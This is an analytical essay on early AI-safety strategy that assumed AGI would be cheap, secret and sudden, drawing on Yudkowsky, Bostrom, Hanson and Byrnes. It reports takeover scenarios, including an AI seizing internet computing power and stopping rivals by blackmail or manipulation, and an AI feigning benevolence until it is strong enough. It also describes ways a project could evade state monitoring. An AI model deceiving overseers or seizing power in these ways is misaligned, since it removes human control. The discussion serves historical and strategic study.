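# Strategies built on the expectation of a cheap, secret AGI project

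## The assumption and the conclusions drawn from it

From about 2000 until well into the 2010s, many writers on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) expected that a small group with modest hardware might build the first machine with general, human-level intelligence, and that outsiders might not notice until afterwards. They concluded that people who understood the danger should try to build the machine first, build it safely, and be careful about what they published. These people should also plan for one project that would keep everyone else from building a dangerous rival, and should not count on governments to regulate the work or even to find it. By December 2026 the largest AI training sites draw around a gigawatt and are visible from orbit, so the expectation no longer fits the leading projects. That doesn't settle whether the advice is also outdated, because each piece depended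 on different parts of the expectation, and some may have had other grounds.

*Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) describes the scenario in which a small team builds a system that goes from unimpressive to far beyond human ability in days, weeks or perhaps months. The system needs so little computing power that the scenario is commonly called "brain in a box in a basement". It reaches that level by improving itself, has no concern for human survival, and arrives in a world much like today's that has made no preparations. Byrnes associates the scenario especially with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute). Byrnes still defends a version of it, but reports that most safety researchers now think it extremely unlikely or already refuted.

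Some writers took the scenario seriously without thinking it the most likely one. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) allowed that the machine might come from a lone hacker or from a very large research programme, depending on the kind of system it was. A system with many parts to tune and a great deal of knowledge to load by hand would need a large project. If the design depended on getting a few basic principles right, a small team or one person might manage it, especially if earlier researchers had published most of what they found.

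### Basic terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI able to do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. In *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, a 2015 survey of the proposals made by then, Sotala and Yampolskiy include unfamiliar kinds of work in that range and point out that a general intelligence need not resemble a human one. Writers differ on how capable a system must be to count as AGI. Byrnes reserves the term for systems that could, for instance, found a company and grow it to a billion dollars in annual revenue with no human help. Superintelligence means an AI far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Sotala and Yampolskiy observe that most accounts give only informal descriptions like these.

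Compute is the computation used to train or run an AI. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single basic step of arithmetic. A training run is the computation that produces one finished model, excluding the experiments that come before it. Running the finished model costs extra, but may cost much less than developing it. Sotala and Yampolskiy note that an AGI that took a fortune to develop could still be cheap to copy.

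A fast takeoff is a jump from unimpressive AI to superintelligence within days, weeks or months, though definitions vary. Bostrom calls a transition fast if it takes minutes, hours or days, moderate if it takes months or years, and slow if it takes decades or centuries. Sotala and Yampolskiy use "hard takeoff" for transitions of up to a few years, because even that might be too short for society to react. The starting point also varies. Bostrom measures from when a machine reaches rough parity with a human adult, while Byrnes measures from when the new kind of AI still looks irrelevant.

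Bostrom says a project has a decisive strategic advantage when its lead in technology and other resources is "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". A short head start can be enough. Suppose a project takes nine months to go from human level to the point where the system does most of the work of improving itself, and three more to reach superintelligence. A rival on the same schedule starts six months later. When the leader finishes, the rival is still three months short of the point where its own progress would accelerate, and the leader can disable it.

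People disagree about how large a jump in ability this takes. In the comments on *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014), part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, one participant offered the Spanish conquests in America as a precedent, in which a few hundred men twice brought down empires of millions. Others replied that the conquests owed much to disease and large numbers of local allies. Paul Christiano, another participant, calculated that a team with a billion-dollar budget that became ten thousand times as productive would still account for only a modest fraction of world output. Christiano agreed with Bostrom that a very fast change in ability could give one project a decisive advantage, especially if it took the world by surprise, but saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional without such a change.

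### Four premises

The scenario combines four claims that can be true or false separately: AGI is cheap to build, it is developed in secret, it arrives suddenly, and it is hard to make safe.

A cheap project could be one that needs little money, few chips or few people. The expectation of such a project rested on a view like that of Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010), who suspected that AI was "primarily a software problem that will require new insight" in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a short statement of the Singularity Institute's position. The hardware figures of the time made that reasonable. Sotala and Yampolskiy cite estimates of the human brain's capacity from 10^14 to 10^17 operations per second. In November 2012 the fastest supercomputer reached about 10^16 and the five-hundredth fastest about 10^13, though operations in a brain and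 in a supercomputer are not exactly equivalent. If the world already had roughly enough hardware, what was missing was an idea, which could occur to anyone. But these figures are for supercomputers, so expecting AGI from a basement project also requires assuming that prices will keep falling or that good software will need much less computing power than the brain does.

The assumption also covers only the final project's costs, not those of the earlier research it builds on. Bostrom's lone programmer would draw on decades of work by other scientists. Byrnes guesses that someone could train a human-level AGI on one gaming graphics chip, but only after a great deal of work to find the right kind of algorithm.

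A project's developers can hide its existence, its progress or its content. A team that nobody has heard of hides its existence. A famous company can hide how advanced its best model is, and a data centre visible from orbit reveals little about what its chips are computing. Outsiders can also miss what matters when nobody is hiding anything. Byrnes thinks the work leading to AGI is being done by researchers who play with toy models and post their papers and code online. Anyone can read this work, but Byrnes expects few people to recognise its importance before it is nearly complete.

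A project's cost does not determine whether it is secret. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb during the Second World War, was both very expensive and secret. It employed about 130,000 people at its peak, most of them construction workers and building operators. The United States shared the project with Britain and Canada but, as Bostrom recounts, concealed it from the Soviet Union, its ally at the time. The secrecy had a limited effect, since the Soviet Union had its own bomb 49 months after the American one, and Bostrom notes that espionage helped the laggard in many races of this kind. The Large Hadron Collider is also expensive, but it is public. A hobbyist who trains a small model at home and publishes the code has a cheap, public project. Some early work on public-key cryptography, which protects messages between people who have never shared a secret key, was cheap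 and secret. It was mathematics and needed no factory. Cryptographers in Britain's communications security group knew two of the field's central ideas from the early 1970s, but academics discovered them only in 1976 and 1978.

Suddenness has its own logic, which Bostrom puts as a rough equation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of skilled design effort that goes into improving a system. Recalcitrance is how strongly the system resists improvement. Bostrom offers no units for either, so the equation only organises the argument, but it does show that a sudden rise can come from low recalcitrance or from high optimization power. Byrnes expects recalcitrance to be low, with perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of research between first getting the right algorithm to work at all and reaching superintelligence. *AI 2027*, a scenario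 that starts from today's language models, also has a sharp takeoff. As Byrnes reads it, though, recalcitrance in that scenario is high and is overcome by millions of person-years of effort, so the takeoff would be sudden but not cheap.

Still, a sudden takeoff is easier if the project is cheap. Bostrom remarks that a project whose system runs on a personal computer could expand it a thousandfold or more for about a million dollars. A project whose system already fills a supercomputer could not, which Bostrom gives as one reason a slow takeoff remains possible.

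The premise that AGI is hard to make safe concerns what the system will try to do. For Yudkowsky and colleagues, the danger is indifference. An AI with goals of its own could have uses for the energy and materials that people need to live, and it might pretend to be benevolent until it was strong enough to stop. Writing better goals in advance is difficult because nobody has a satisfactory formal account of human values. In Sotala and Yampolskiy's example, a machine told to satisfy as many human preferences as possible might alter people's brains so that they wanted things that were easy to provide. None of this depends on how much the project costs or whether it is secret. But the number of projects matters. Sotala and Yampolskiy insist that a few safe AGIs are not enough and that a proposal must also keep nearly all the others from doing serious harm, and there may be a great many others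 if AGI is cheap.

### Five conclusions

The boldest advice was to build the first AGI yourself and make it safe. Yudkowsky (2008) had planned mainly for the case in which the first AI has to be friendly. In 2010, Yudkowsky and colleagues described the Singularity Institute's main approach as promoting AI whose benevolent motives would stay stable as it improved itself. They also wrote that the institute was too small to carry out all the research it wanted. For such a small group to consider building AGI itself, AGI would have to be cheap. It would also have to arrive suddenly, since otherwise being first would decide little, and be hard to make safe, since otherwise it would hardly matter who built it first.

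Keeping research private makes the most sense when an idea is most of what a rival lacks. Publishing the idea gives away less if the rival also needs a hundred thousand chips. The advice assumes that a group can keep the content of its work hidden and that AGI is hard to make safe, since otherwise a rival's success would do no harm. Byrnes adds that if AGI comes suddenly, with so little work remaining, the only way to slow down for testing is for one group to be far ahead, keep its algorithms secret and use its lead to be cautious.

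The plan for one project to stop all the others requires a lead big enough to act on, and therefore sudden progress. It also requires most AGIs to be dangerous, since there would otherwise be no case for stopping them. The case for the plan is stronger if AGI is cheap to build, because there could then be so many rivals that bargaining with each of them looks hopeless.

Writers gave several reasons for expecting little from regulation. Byrnes argued that AGI would be cheap enough for tens of thousands of people and organisations around the world to train once the new method was known, and that a government that knew the location of every giant data centre would be only slightly better off. In Bostrom's account, a takeoff lasting decades would give nations time to negotiate treaties and design ways to enforce them, but in one lasting months they could at best apply the institutions they already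 had. Yudkowsky and colleagues thought a restrictive treaty would be difficult to enforce because AI promised such large benefits and such an edge over competitors. This reason is separate from the four premises and would apply equally to an expensive, conspicuous AGI.

Expecting little from monitoring comes close to restating the premise that AGI is hidden, so that premise needs its own explanation. The usual one was that AGI would be cheap to develop. Bostrom, for example, observed that AI research "requires only a personal computer". If AGI also arrived suddenly, a warning might come too late to use.

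In the table, "needs" marks a premise that the usual argument for a conclusion directly depends on, and "helps" marks one that strengthens the argument.

| Conclusion | Cheap | Hidden | Sudden | Hard to make safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build the first AGI safely yourself | needs | – | needs | needs |
| Keep research private | helps | needs | helps | needs |
| Have one project stop the rest | helps | – | needs | needs |
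| Expect little from regulation | needs | helps | helps | – |
| Expect little from monitoring | helps | needs | helps | – |

These entries record how the arguments look at first sight. A conclusion may still hold without one of its premises if it has other support. The table also has no column for the competitive case against treaties. The later sections test the links one by one, beginning with the plans formed between 2000 and 2013 for a single small project.

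## 2000–2013: Planning for one small project

Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded the Singularity Institute on 27 July 2000 to build AGI. Its early tax forms gave its mission as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". "Friendly" was Yudkowsky's term for an AI with benevolent goals. These details come from a history that an AI system compiled from the institute's documents for Wei Dai, who had argued against the plan since 2004. Dai (2025) posted the history in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, during a discussion of whether the plan had ever been good.

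At first the founders wanted to reach smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, because they assumed that a more intelligent machine would also be more moral. In 2001, Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* described the features and cognitive architecture that a benevolent AI would need, though the institute later dated its turn to the problem of making an AI's goals safe to around 2003. It still expected to build the AI itself, or to see a very similar group do it. In a 2011 video, Yudkowsky explained that the job was to work out how to build a Friendly AI and then to build one: "Someone has to do it. 'Someone' is us."

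### Why modest hardware looked sufficient

A group that small could build AGI only if the hardware was affordable. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, had already argued that it soon would be. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, started from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because biologists understand its job and robot vision programs do a similar one. A retina checks about a million points for edges and movement, ten times a second. A robot program needs about 100 instructions for each check, so matching a retina takes:

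1,000,000 checks × 100 instructions × 10 times a second = 10^9 instructions a second

The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina. Assuming that the rest of the brain does about as much useful computing for its volume as the retina does, the whole brain performs about 10^14 instructions a second, the bottom of the range that Sotala and Yampolskiy later cited. Moravec used chess as a check. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had about a thirtieth of the estimated power of a brain. The estimate is consistent with that result if Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brain's power to chess, which Moravec thought plausible but did not measure.

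In 1998 the most powerful supercomputers were within a factor of a hundred of the estimate of the brain's computing power, but they cost tens of millions of dollars. Moravec doubted that anyone would dedicate one to imitating a single human when real humans were so much cheaper. Machines with human-like abilities would make economic sense once their "brains" cost about $1,000. AI programs of the time typically ran on about 5 × 10^8 instructions a second, so they needed a 200,000-fold increase, or between 17 and 18 doublings. At the 1980s pace of one doubling every 18 months, that would take about 26 years, until around 2024. Moravec himself forecast that cheap machines would match the brain in the 2020s.

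The $1,000 was the price of running such a mind. Moravec expected the training to happen on big computers "at the factory", perhaps a thousand times as powerful as the one in each robot. They would process large sets of examples under human supervision and copy the results into every machine. A thousand times $1,000 is $1 million, so on these figures a small organisation could have afforded the training too.

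In *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk*, Yudkowsky (2008) gave hardware less weight. Yudkowsky thought futurists talked about it because it is easier to measure than progress in understanding intelligence. Better hardware does reduce how much researchers need to understand to build an AI. Natural selection is the extreme case, since it produced human intelligence through enormous trial and error and no understanding. But Yudkowsky saw no reason why more computing power would make it easier to build a Friendly AI, and concluded that cheap computing mostly helped people who did not know what they were doing. In a draft of the same chapter, Yudkowsky (2006) described how this could end in catastrophe if researchers pile up algorithms that work, never understand how the combined system works, and believe without good reason that it will be friendly.

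Yudkowsky's route to a cheap project differed from Moravec's. Moravec expected AI to improve as researchers got faster machines, and blamed much of the field's slow progress before 1990 on weak computers. Yudkowsky expected careful researchers to succeed through insight. He thought they would not need the supercomputers of the day, because brute force would not solve the problem of making an AI Friendly.

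### Local, majoritarian and unanimous strategies

The chapter's tenth section sorts plans for reducing risk by how much cooperation they need. A unanimous strategy needs everyone to cooperate, so one person or a small group can ruin it. A majoritarian strategy needs most members of a large existing group, such as a country's voters, a legislature or the states in the United Nations. A local strategy needs only enough will, talent and money in one place to complete a particular task.

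Yudkowsky considered unanimous strategies unworkable, though people kept proposing them. Majoritarian strategies sometimes work, but they take decades, much effort and some luck. History books make them look more successful than they are by mostly leaving out the movements that achieved nothing. Local strategies are usually the most plausible. Yudkowsky wrote that raising $100 million is hard, but vastly easier than pushing through a global political change.

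Comparing the difficulty of raising money with that of achieving global political change makes the local strategy look easier than it is, because the money only allows the research to begin, while the political change is the campaign's final goal. A fairer comparison would be between achieving that change and solving the research problem, which Yudkowsky described as extremely difficult.

Which strategy could work depends on what AIs would be able to do. Yudkowsky considered four cases:

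| What an unFriendly AI could do | What Friendly AIs could do | Strategy required |
|---|---|---|
| The first AI could not cause a global catastrophe by itself | A Friendly majority could protect people from an unFriendly minority | Majoritarian |
| The first AI could not cause a global catastrophe by itself | One Friendly AI, working with human institutions, could hold off any number of unFriendly ones | Local, and easy |
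| The first AI past some key threshold could wipe out humanity | The first AI past the same threshold could stop hostile AIs or secure humanity's survival in some other way | Local, but very difficult |
| A single AI could destroy humanity despite the efforts of Friendly ones | No AI could stop researchers from building one AI after another, or solve the problem in some other way | Unanimous, and so hopeless |

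In the majoritarian case, ordinary policy might be enough. Most researchers would not want to build an unFriendly AI, and they could copy a safe method once someone had found it. Laws might require them to publish their safety plans, or penalise those whose AIs did damage. Some would still make mistakes, but the Friendly majority of AIs could cope. In the easy local case, people would have to be able to identify the Friendly AIs and give them revocable power.

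The last case is hopeless because the world keeps taking a risk that eventually proves fatal, but Yudkowsky thought this case unlikely. The same reasoning counts against building AIs that deliberately stay below some level of ability. Unless they can defeat or prevent stronger AIs, somebody will eventually build a stronger one. Yudkowsky also thought humanity cannot choose whether a single defector can cause a catastrophe, because that depends on which AI designs are possible.

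Yudkowsky planned mainly for the difficult local case, in which everything depends on the first AI to cross some threshold. The chapter gives three examples of this first-mover effect. In one, an AI becomes good enough at improving itself to reach superintelligence within weeks, before any other project is strong enough to resist it. In another, two AIs are almost level, but one solves protein folding three days ahead of the other and invents molecular nanotechnology, which builds things atom by atom, six hours ahead. It can then shut its rival down. In the third, an AI takes over the internet's computing power, keeps others from using it, and stops rival projects through economic dominance, covert action, blackmail or manipulation.

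If there is such an effect, someone has to get Friendly AI right only once, in one place, but they must do it on the first attempt and before anyone else builds an AI to a lower standard. This was the argument for a project like the institute's. It relied on the first AI to hold off all later ones, a role that writers later narrowed to a single "pivotal act".

### Planning for a sharp jump

The difficult case depends on the possibility that an AI's abilities could rise very quickly, and Yudkowsky used the first nuclear reactor to explain how this could happen. Enrico Fermi's team built it in Chicago in 1942 by stacking layers of uranium and graphite. A nuclear reaction dies out if k, the average number of further fissions that each fission causes, is below 1. The team added material slowly, but once k reached 1.0006, the reaction sustained itself and its intensity doubled about every two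 minutes.

Suppose that each improvement an AI makes to itself leads, on average, to k more. If k stays at 0.9994, one improvement leads to an expected total of 1 ÷ (1 − k), or about 1,700. If k stays at 1.0006, the expected total is infinite. Steady research could therefore produce an abrupt result by raising k slightly, from below 1 to above it. The analogy illustrates how a threshold could work, but it isn't evidence that AI has one. An AI might also run out of easy improvements, which would lower k again.

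Yudkowsky had other reasons for expecting a jump. Humans became far more capable than their ancestors even though selection pressure and brain growth had both been gradual. A promising prototype might also attract $100 million from speculators, enough to buy a thousand times as much computing power. He doubted that this would produce a thousand times the intelligence, but was not confident enough to rely on that.

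These arguments persuaded Yudkowsky that sharp jumps were the most likely outcome. He was still unwilling to give a narrow range of forecasts, and he required that a strategy not leave people worse off if no sharp jump came. In that case, it should be possible to switch to making most AIs Friendly. Wrongly expecting slow progress seemed a more serious mistake, because a plan designed for it could fail catastrophically if everything depended on the first AI. An AI designed to stay Friendly through rapid self-improvement would probably stay Friendly under easier conditions, just as a bridge built for trucks can also carry cars.

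This is a good argument for doing the harder technical research, but it doesn't cover the rest of the strategy. Yudkowsky himself says a majoritarian strategy needs decades of political work. A group that waits to see whether progress is slow before it starts building a movement loses that time, even if its technical work is still useful. The hedge would have been stronger if other people had begun the political work meanwhile.

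### Cheap, hidden or sudden

The chapter's $100 million was far more than the institute had, though it is a small sum for a government or a large company. *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, an outside assessment of the institute as a charity, concluded that withholding funds would probably serve its mission better than donating. The example of the speculators suggests that a project could start more cheaply. If $100 million buys a thousandfold increase in computing power, the original prototype ran on roughly $100,000 worth. But Yudkowsky doubted that AI would be easy even when it finally came, and expected several groups to make an enormous effort before one of them succeeded.

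If an AI that crosses the threshold can stop all its rivals, this first-mover effect holds whether the AI cost a hundred thousand dollars or a hundred billion. But a higher cost changes who can carry out the local strategy. One organisation may still be enough, but one like the Singularity Institute could no longer afford it.

Secrecy plays a smaller part. Yudkowsky did not predict that the first project would hide, and none of the three examples requires it to. The chapter comes closest to the subject when it discusses whether governments could regulate supercomputers. Yudkowsky could imagine rules that worked for the few very expensive machines that counted as supercomputers at the time. But laptops would eventually match those machines, and watches, phones and dishwashers already contained computers. Regulators trying to stop the spread of nuclear weapons can focus on plutonium and enriched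 uranium. AI had no such scarce ingredient, and only a lack of knowledge held the danger back. An AI project would not need anything as large and conspicuous as a uranium enrichment plant.

Yudkowsky was therefore unwilling to rely on such rules and did not support them, partly because AI researchers would fight them and the benefit was uncertain. But he would not have put much effort into opposing them, since researchers working on Friendly AI would not need supercomputers. If that was right, the rules would have slowed the people using brute force without much affecting the careful ones, which is a better argument for the rules than Yudkowsky allowed.

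Outsiders could also misjudge progress that nobody was hiding. Yudkowsky thought the gap between the least intelligent human and Einstein, which looks huge to people, was tiny compared with the full range of possible minds. An AI might look stupid for years, because it could not yet speak fluently or write a scientific paper, and then cross that gap in as little as a month, though he did not expect exactly this to happen.

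The strategy therefore depended mainly on the premise of a sudden jump. Cost mattered because the institute hoped to be the group that succeeded. The difficulty of detecting a project mattered mainly to the case against regulation. Yudkowsky also thought that halting a technology tends to require everyone's cooperation, and that even slowing one down requires a majority's, which is difficult to get. This objection would apply even if projects were easy to detect. He later supported an international halt nonetheless.

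### Hanson's objection

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, doubted that one small team could get so far ahead of everyone else. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the blog posts in which the two argued about this in late 2008. Hanson asked readers to imagine a company called UberTool that has found a set of tools unusually good at improving one another. It plans to spend millions developing them, keep the main improvements to itself, and emerge only when its costs are low enough for it to dominate most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that the company had even a tiny chance of succeeding.

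The closest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that people could use computers to make better computer tools. He led a skilled team that worked on this for years, and in 1968 it showed a thousand computer professionals their first mouse, along with video conferencing and hypertext. Engelbart never suggested that the team might take over the world. The team had the right general idea and a long head start, but it did not become radically productive, even at improving its own tools. It lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up.

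Hanson thought that most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few large ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of people who build and use the tools. So he didn't think Engelbart had missed some crucial idea, and even visiting the future to see modern tools would probably not have helped him much. Similarly, *Lone Genius Bias and Returns on Additional Researchers*, a forum post, points out that Einstein supplied only the initial theory for the atomic bomb, though people sometimes credit him with inventing it.

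Hanson then listed factors that widen or narrow the gap between competitors. The gap grows if success depends on a few crucial choices, or if early wins make later wins easier. It shrinks if competitors share standards, need things from one another, or can learn what the others are doing. The origin of life had a single winner, and no trace of any alternative remains. The gains from farming and industry were spread more evenly, which Hanson attributed mainly to information leaking much more easily.

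Yudkowsky agreed with the whole list after Hanson reworded one sentence, but added reasons why AI might favour a single winner. The more competitors' designs differ, the more their results will vary, and the less they may be able to use common standards. An AI that seized poorly defended computers on the internet could also keep others from using them. Engelbart had been willing to share the mouse with other scientists, but AI projects with different values had less reason to cooperate. The most important factor for Yudkowsky was how quickly a competitor can use its output to become more productive. He thought this feedback explained why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart's team had not. Hanson still could not see why AIs would have a greater cumulative advantage than teams of people with tools.

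Neither had an example that settled the question. Engelbart's tools helped people think but did not redesign them, so his team's failure is weak evidence about a machine that can rewrite itself. Human brains are a single precedent, from a time before anyone could publish or copy an idea. The disagreement is mainly about whether an AI would supply most of its own later improvements or continue to depend on thousands of insights from others.

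None of this required AGI to be cheap, and Hanson's list suggests that a higher cost could make it easier for one project to get ahead. Results vary more when competitors have unequal resources, and the best tends to lead the second best by more when there are fewer competitors. An expensive AGI would exclude most small teams, but the few that remained might be further apart in progress. The list also suggests that secrecy has mixed effects. A project that keeps its discoveries private is harder to copy, but if Hanson is right about the small insights, it also needs to keep learning from everyone else.

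### Who would check the work

Dai raised a different objection, which would apply even if a small team could win. Dai described the institute's approach as fast and secretive, and argued that nobody could trust such a team's checks on its own work, however thorough. Cryptographers have published security proofs, let the whole research community examine them, and discovered years later that an assumption was wrong. Friendly AI was a harder problem with a much shorter history, and a closed team would have no outside critics to correct its biases. Dai also saw no legitimate way for such a team to decide how to use the power it would gain.

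Another participant replied that a team could attempt the problem and not build the AI if it failed. If a solution had survived comprehensive scrutiny, going ahead might be right, given the stakes and the difficulty of every alternative. But a small team has few people to provide that scrutiny, and bringing in outsiders means giving up some secrecy. Dai's criticism would apply equally to a secret project with a hundred thousand chips.

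The institute and its mission were public, and Dai's post cites an account in which Yudkowsky's publicity helped create a competitor. Shane Legg learned of the idea of AGI from a talk Yudkowsky gave in 2000, and co-founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010 after Yudkowsky had introduced its founders to the investor Peter Thiel. A commenter objected that this resulted from talking about AGI, which the institute could have done without planning to build it, and that DeepMind probably never saw the institute as a serious rival.

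According to Dai, the institute moved away from its plan mainly because making AI safe turned out to be technically harder than it had expected, a reason unrelated to the price of computers. In April 2013 it announced that it would do less public outreach and focus on the mathematics of Friendly AI. That year it also changed its bylaws to list research, raising awareness and giving advice among its purposes, and to say that it would build a smarter-than-human intelligence "as necessary". Luke Muehlhauser, who had agreed the wording with Yudkowsky as a compromise, hoped that building one would not be necessary.

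## 2014: Bostrom on whether an AGI project could be detected

Yudkowsky had mostly asked what a small group should do while few others took the danger seriously. In *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, also asked whether governments would notice such a group and what they would do about it. He made a series of conditional claims about who would look, when and for what, but did not predict that the first AGI project would stay hidden. He expected anyone looking for AI projects to look mainly for people, because he thought the research needed no conspicuous equipment.

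### How large the project would be

Bostrom thought the size of the winning project depended on the technology. Whole brain emulation, scanning a human brain in fine detail and running a working copy on a computer, might take an industrial operation with hundreds of scanning machines. Enhancing human intelligence biologically would take many inventions and tests, and so probably a whole industry or a national programme. AI was harder to assess, so he did not rule out even a lone hacker succeeding.

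Cheap hardware favours small projects. If computers are already much faster than AGI software needs by the time somebody writes it, a rich project gains little from buying bigger ones. Bostrom thought this might increase the danger, since large projects might be more likely to make their AI safe. But in an endnote he allowed that if safety is much harder to achieve than capability, and a project's size is a poor guide to its competence, the rare team able to solve the problem might be a small one, because small teams probably vary more in competence. This is a better argument for backing a small project than the hope that small teams are good on average, but it gives no way to recognise the exceptional team in advance.

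Bostrom also distinguished the people who build a system from the people who control it. The engineers of the Manhattan Project answered to the US military, which answered to the government and ultimately to an electorate of about a tenth of the world's adults. All of humanity could also sponsor a project that employed a single scientist. A government that finds a small team can take it over, so a cheap AGI need not remain in private hands.

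### Whether governments would look

Bostrom thought governments would probably try to nationalize any project on their territory that they believed was close to a takeoff. A powerful state might also try to acquire foreign projects through espionage, theft, kidnapping, bribery, threats or conquest, and might destroy any it could not acquire. A private team that hoped to decide how to use its AGI therefore had a strong reason to avoid attention, even if it was doing nothing illegal.

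Bostrom wrote in 2014 that intelligence agencies did not seem to be looking very hard for AGI projects. He attributed this to the general belief that superintelligence was nowhere near, though he added in an endnote that an agency that was looking might not show it. If prestigious scientists came to believe that superintelligence had a substantial chance of arriving soon, he expected that the major agencies would probably start to monitor the groups and individuals doing relevant research. They could then promptly nationalize any project that made enough progress. If political leaders took the risk seriously, they might also regulate or ban civilian work in sensitive areas.

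The difficulty of monitoring depended on its purpose. To keep track of the leader, an agency might only have to watch the few projects with the most resources. To prevent all unauthorized work, it would have to cover many small projects and individuals, since each could make at least some progress. Larks, a participant in Katja Grace's online reading group, pointed out that if governments can take over the most successful projects more easily than they can ban the rest, they have a reason to try to outrun the small teams with projects of their own. Being able to detect only the large projects could therefore encourage a race.

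### Watching people

Bostrom thought brain emulation would be comparatively easy to monitor because it requires a lot of physical capital. AI research, by contrast, "requires only a personal computer", and researchers could do some of the theory with pen and paper. He thought agencies could still identify capable researchers, because most people with the ability and a serious, long-standing interest in AGI publish papers, speak at conferences, post on internet forums or take degrees at leading computer science departments. They also write to one another, so an agency could find more of them by mapping who communicates with whom.

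Bostrom's ideas about evasion also concern people and their work. A project that was secret from the beginning could pose as an ordinary software company. Only a careful reading of its code would show what it was building. That requires highly skilled staff, so an agency could examine only a few suspects this way. Reliable lie detection would make such projects much easier to find. In the endnotes, Bostrom suggests that encryption might let a secret team work from scattered locations, and that a totalitarian state might put scientists in the relevant fields into work camps. He does not propose counting computers or measuring a site's electricity use, which would make little sense if a project needs only a personal computer.

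This kind of surveillance suited AGI research in 2014, when few people worked on it openly and many of them knew one another. It becomes harder as the field grows, because a search for people with a computer science degree and an interest in AI then turns up far too many. It would also miss capable newcomers who had never published or posted anything.

A project's results might also reveal it. In the reading group, a participant called TRIZ-Ingenieur imagined a hedge fund that secretly builds a self-improving AI to trade, break codes and read business documents. In this scenario, other traders would notice the fund's success at once, and an insider-trading investigation would soon expose the project, before the AI had learned to influence politicians or defend itself against being switched off. However, a patient team could avoid this by not trading until its system was much stronger.

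### How governments might still miss it

Even an agency watching the right people might not understand what they had achieved. Bostrom expected a steady series of advances to precede brain emulation, but thought AI might look hopeless until an unexpected breakthrough left the goal only a few steps away. Governments could also be slow to accept what some outsiders already understood. A political or religious controversy might make the subject taboo, or respected scientists might avoid it because it was associated with hype. Something similar had happened in the two "AI winters", when the field fell out of favour. Companies might lobby to protect a profitable business, and academics might unite against critics of their work.

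For these reasons Bostrom would not rule out a total intelligence failure, especially if the breakthrough came before the public took much interest in the subject. Political leaders might also ignore a correct warning. To get the American bomb project started, the physicist Leó Szilárd persuaded his colleague Eugene Wigner to persuade Albert Einstein to sign a letter to President Roosevelt. Roosevelt remained sceptical even after the project had reached its full size, and so did his successor, Harry Truman. Neither low cost nor secrecy explains their doubt, since the project was one of the largest in the world and Roosevelt's own government was paying for it.

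Bostrom then gave a reason to plan for an unnoticed project even if one was unlikely. Private individuals can do the most when states and other large players are unaware of the project, or when early work affects how those players get involved. Activists who want the greatest expected impact might therefore focus on these scenarios, even if they think states are more likely to end up in charge.

This reasoning depends on how likely states are to be oblivious. Suppose that a small group has twenty times as much influence if they are. If there is a 10% chance of this, those scenarios account for about 69% of the influence the group can expect to have. If the chance is 1%, they account for about 17%. So the argument still holds given some evidence against hidden projects, but enough evidence would defeat it. Grace also noted that activists could try to change the probability by getting large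 players to pay attention, if they thought the outcome would be better that way.

### The lead and the length of the takeoff

Whether a project gets a decisive strategic advantage depends partly on how its lead compares with the length of the takeoff. To see what leads are typical, Bostrom looked at six twentieth-century technologies over which the United States and the Soviet Union competed. The figures for these leads are approximate.

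| Technology | First | Second | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 49 |
| Fusion bomb | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union, 1955 | 36 |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, 1957 | United States, 1958 | 4 |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, 1961 | United States, 1961 | 1 |
| Intercontinental ballistic missile | United States, 1959 | Soviet Union, 1960 | 4 |
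| Missile with several separately aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | 60 |

The Soviet Union tested a bomb with some fusion reactions in 1953, but Bostrom counts the 1955 device as its first true fusion bomb, which fits his 36-month gap. All six gaps are longer than a fast takeoff and shorter than a slow one, as he defined them.

Suppose one AI project leads another by four months, as in the satellite race. If a takeoff lasts a week, the leader finishes more than three months before its rival begins. If it lasts 20 years, or 240 months, the rival is 236 months into its own takeoff when the leader finishes. With steady progress, the two would be almost level, and neither could dictate to the other.

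Progress might not be steady, however. Bostrom compared the projects to two cyclists climbing a hill, where the gap widens once the first reaches the top and speeds down the other side. One of his simple growth models shows how large the effect could be. Up to a "crossover" point, outside effort doubles the system's capability every 18 months. After that, the system does more of the work of improving itself than outsiders do, and its capability, I, grows according to

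dI/dt = (c + I) × I

where c is the constant outside effort and I equals c at the crossover. The next doubling takes only 7.5 months, and capability reaches a thousand times its crossover level after about 18 months. A rival on the same curve but four months behind has then reached only about six times the crossover level. Even a rival one month behind has reached only about 25 times. The formula predicts infinite capability at 18 months, so it cannot hold for long, and Bostrom offered it only as an illustration.

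Detection matters because a lead is only useful while others cannot copy or stop the leader. Suppose a government needs three months to recognise a dangerous project and shut it down. To stop a takeoff that lasts a week, it must start about 12 weeks before the takeoff begins, when there may be little to see, whereas with a 20-year takeoff it can start well after the beginning. Bostrom thought a takeoff of months or years could stay secret among a small group of insiders, but that if agencies already considered AI a security priority, they would probably have the most promising private projects under surveillance.

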